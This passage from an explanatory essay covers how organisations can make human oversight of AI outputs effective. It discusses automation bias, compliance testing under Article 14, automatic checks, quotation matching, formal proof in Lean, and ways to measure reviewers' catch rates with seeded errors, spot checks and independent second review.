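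A single missed error doesn't prove automation bias, since careful reviewers also miss some errors. Laux and Ruschemeier write that proving it usually takes evidence from many decisions, and that someone must know what the right decisions were. People can dispute what is right, as when a developer and an employer disagree about whether a hiring shortlist is fair.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of enforcing the duty. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training and that the system has a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect faulty outputs. The checklist takes few resources, but an auditor using it may approve oversight that catches no faulty outputs. The test measures directly whether oversight works, but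 it requires experts in running such studies, and an organisation may have to repeat it whenever the system or the staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding a test where the result is unclear.

The technical standard for Article 14 may require some testing. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft published in August 2026 by the German standards body DIN, has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The two clauses take up less than a page together, which leaves little room to specify how many errors a test should contain or what catch rate is good enough. The public consultation on the draft closed on 7 October.

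Poor oversight can be worse than none if it reassures people. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes strong evidence that people are more comfortable with an AI system when a human is involved, but much weaker evidence that the human improves its decisions. A patient may trust the knee reply because a doctor approved it, even if the doctor changed nothing.

### Should oversight stop depending on people's judgement?

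Naito argues that institutions open to all submitters, such as patent offices and journals, need a way to limit their workload without judging the content of submissions. Their yearly workload is the number of submissions multiplied by the hours each takes to review properly. If this load grows by 30% a year and staffing is otherwise constant, doubling the staff once would postpone a shortage of reviewers by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. Cutting the load once by 95% would postpone it by 11.4 years, but only slower growth in the load would make a lasting difference.

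Using an AI system to select the best submissions would bring back the risk of AI errors, and using people would take up the time the institution is trying to save. Naito therefore proposes counting features such as pages, claims and references, and capping the total that reviewers receive. Submitters over the cap would have to wait. There is some evidence that reviewers do worse with less time. When promotions leave patent examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

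A cap protects reviewers' time but doesn't find errors. In Naito's simulation, which uses assumed growth rates, the cap adds a median of three years. The argument doesn't apply to a hospital with a fixed staff, where the number of patients limits the number of drafts, or to work that software can check for correctness.

For that kind of work, an organisation could go further and let automatic checks replace the reader. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, raises the main objection, which is that tests and proof checkers compare a program with a stated requirement but cannot establish that the requirement is what people need. Someone with authority over the requirement has to decide that. The paper still recommends automatic checks wherever they exist, and it does not conclude that a person must approve every output.

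### Running tests and matching sources

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a hospital wants a program that warns doctors when a patient takes more than 4,000 mg of acetaminophen a day. An AI system writes the program and 50 tests, and every test passes. But the program ignores the acetaminophen in cold remedies, and the tests miss this error because each test patient takes only one medicine. The AI system misunderstood the task, and that misunderstanding affected both the program and the tests.

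Using several AI systems reduces failures but doesn't eliminate them. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents using 23 models produce 48 versions of a program from one written specification. Taking a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. The failures that versions shared were concentrated in difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which a person would have had to clarify.

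People can also run the wrong tests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault.

Software can check a quotation by searching the source for the same words, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation. This would catch invented quotations like those in the Delaware lawyer's brief, just as a database lookup catches fabricated citations. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends giving reviewers each extracted figure with the exact passage it came from and its location. A reviewer can then look at one line instead of searching the whole document.

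A match shows only that the words or numbers are in the source. In Beck's emissions experiment, a figure from the wrong year would have passed this check because it was in the table. Quotations have the same limit, as a case without AI shows. New York University Press withdrew a 2025 book because its author had attributed a passage in a court ruling to Michael Behe, a proponent of intelligent design, according to Retraction Watch's *University press removes book about intelligent design for misquoting ID proponent*. A search of the ruling would have found the passage, but a person would still have had to determine whose words they were.

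Automatic checks can even find omissions if someone has specified what must be present. A hospital could require any reply about pain to a patient on warfarin to warn against ibuprofen. Software could then hold back the knee reply even if the doctor didn't notice the missing warning. A pharmacist would have to write the rule once and keep it up to date, which is probably easier than remembering the warning for every message. Such a rule can't determine whether this patient should rest the knee or see a specialist.

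### Formal proof

A formal proof saves the reader more reading than any other check. Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013, lets mathematicians write a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, notes in *Lean* (2026) that other programs can check the exported proof independently. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that this reduces the need for repeated manual checking. A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proof but still has to read the theorem and its definitions.

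A small mistake in the statement of a theorem can make its proof worthless. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. It can be written as "for every number n, there is a larger number p such that p is prime and p + 2 is prime." If someone types "or" instead of the last "and", only one of the two has to be prime. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is then enough to prove the statement, and Lean would accept it.

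This risk matters because AI systems now often write the theorem as well as the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, a tool that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and develops a proof. A separate checker verifies every step, but a mathematician still has to compare the translation with the original problem.

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). On 6 October 2026, the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems. It withdrew three manuscripts because of errors less than 24 hours later, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. More of the manuscripts may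 be faulty, since mathematicians are unlikely to have read all 722 in a day.

The Xena Project, a group that promotes formal proof, reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code. That is about 325 papers, which leaves nearly 400 whose arguments people have to follow line by line. A proof checker would catch a sign error in the middle of an argument, because the next step would no longer follow, but it would miss one in the theorem itself if the altered theorem happened to be true.

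Formal proof also works for software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved that it meets its specification.

A proof of this kind covers only the properties that someone has written down. Suppose a company proves that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is far stronger than running a million tests because it covers every input in the range, but it doesn't show that the program calculates the right answer or keeps one customer's data from another. Someone has to decide which properties matter and whether the size limit is realistic. Proofs about software can also depend on assumptions about the hardware and the compiler (the program that translates the code for the machine), as the seL4 proof did.

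### How an organisation can test its own reviewers

Letters, clinical notes and legal briefs will still need readers, and an organisation can find out how well they read them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends recording whether a reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, changes a correct output or passes an unclear case to someone else, but ordinary records can't show which errors were accepted.

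A correction rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer can tell right items from wrong ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 items are wrong. One reviewer corrects all 10, while another changes 10 correct items and leaves every error. Both have a correction rate of 10%. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends combining correction rates with the reasons for rejections, the time spent and a close look at individual cases.

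**Seeded errors** let a clinic measure its catch rate directly. The clinic could take a reply that an expert has verified, change one detail and put it in a doctor's queue. The software would have to stop the altered reply from reaching a patient even if the doctor approved it. If doctors caught 30 of 50 seeded errors, the clinic's true catch rate for such errors would probably lie between 46% and 73%. A doctor who caught three of five could have a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so a clinic can use a small audit to estimate its overall catch rate but not an individual doctor's. The clinic should also include unaltered replies to count false alarms.

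The clinic could also learn why doctors miss errors. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, compares a neutral request with an explicit instruction to look for mistakes. If doctors caught 40% of the seeded errors in ordinary work and 80% when told to look for them, most of them would have the necessary knowledge but need more time or better prompts. If they caught 40% both times, a reference tool or training might help more.

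The best evidence that test cases can work comes from medical images. Radiologists didn't recognise the test mammograms hidden in their workload, and feedback on test images changed how medical labellers judged blood cells. Test letters may be harder to disguise, because a planted error has to agree with everything else in the patient's chart.

**Spot checks** measure the natural errors that remain. An expert thoroughly checks a random sample of approved outputs, as Zhou and colleagues did when they compared signed notes with recordings. If the clinic also keeps the original drafts, the expert can work out what share of the errors the doctors removed. Rare errors need large samples, because even if the expert finds no serious error in 300 letters, the true rate could still be about 1 in 100.

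A partial check can be worthwhile when a full one isn't. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which looked for one seeded error in drafts based on companies' financial statements. Each look at a line of a statement took 3 minutes, and each missed error lost 10 hours. The last column is calculated from those times and the catch rates.

| Lines checked | Errors caught | Time | Pays if more than this share of drafts is faulty |
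|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 3 minutes | 1.6% |
| 3 | 48% | 9 minutes | 3.1% |
| 9 | 100% | 27 minutes | 4.5% |

At these prices, checking one well-chosen line is the best option when between 1.6% and 5.9% of drafts are faulty. Above 5.9%, checking all nine lines is better. Each catch rate comes from only 25 faulty drafts, and a person might choose lines differently. A clinic could do the same calculation if it knew its doctors' catch rates and could put a price on a missed error.

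In an **independent second review**, another person checks the same output without seeing the first person's verdict. Article 14 requires a version of this for some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for the police and border control. Because either person can block a match, the rule stops more false matches but also rejects more correct ones. If each reviewer wrongly rejected 10% of correct matches, independently of the other, the pair would reject 19%.

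The gain from a second reviewer, like that from a second AI system, depends on whether the two miss different errors. If each catches 60 of 100 errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84. But if neither can detect 30 of the errors, and each independently catches 60 of the other 70, together they catch only about 69. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programming teams that worked separately still made related mistakes, so the lower figure may be closer to what a clinic would get.

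A second review also lets the clinic estimate how many errors both people missed. If the first person finds 60, the second finds 60 and 36 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 60 / 36, or 100. Biologists use the same formula to estimate the number of fish in a lake. But if 30 of the 100 errors were invisible to both people and each still found 60, about 51 would be on both lists and the estimate would be 70, which leaves out the invisible errors. The clinic would discover the problem only if someone thought to plant an error of the same kind.
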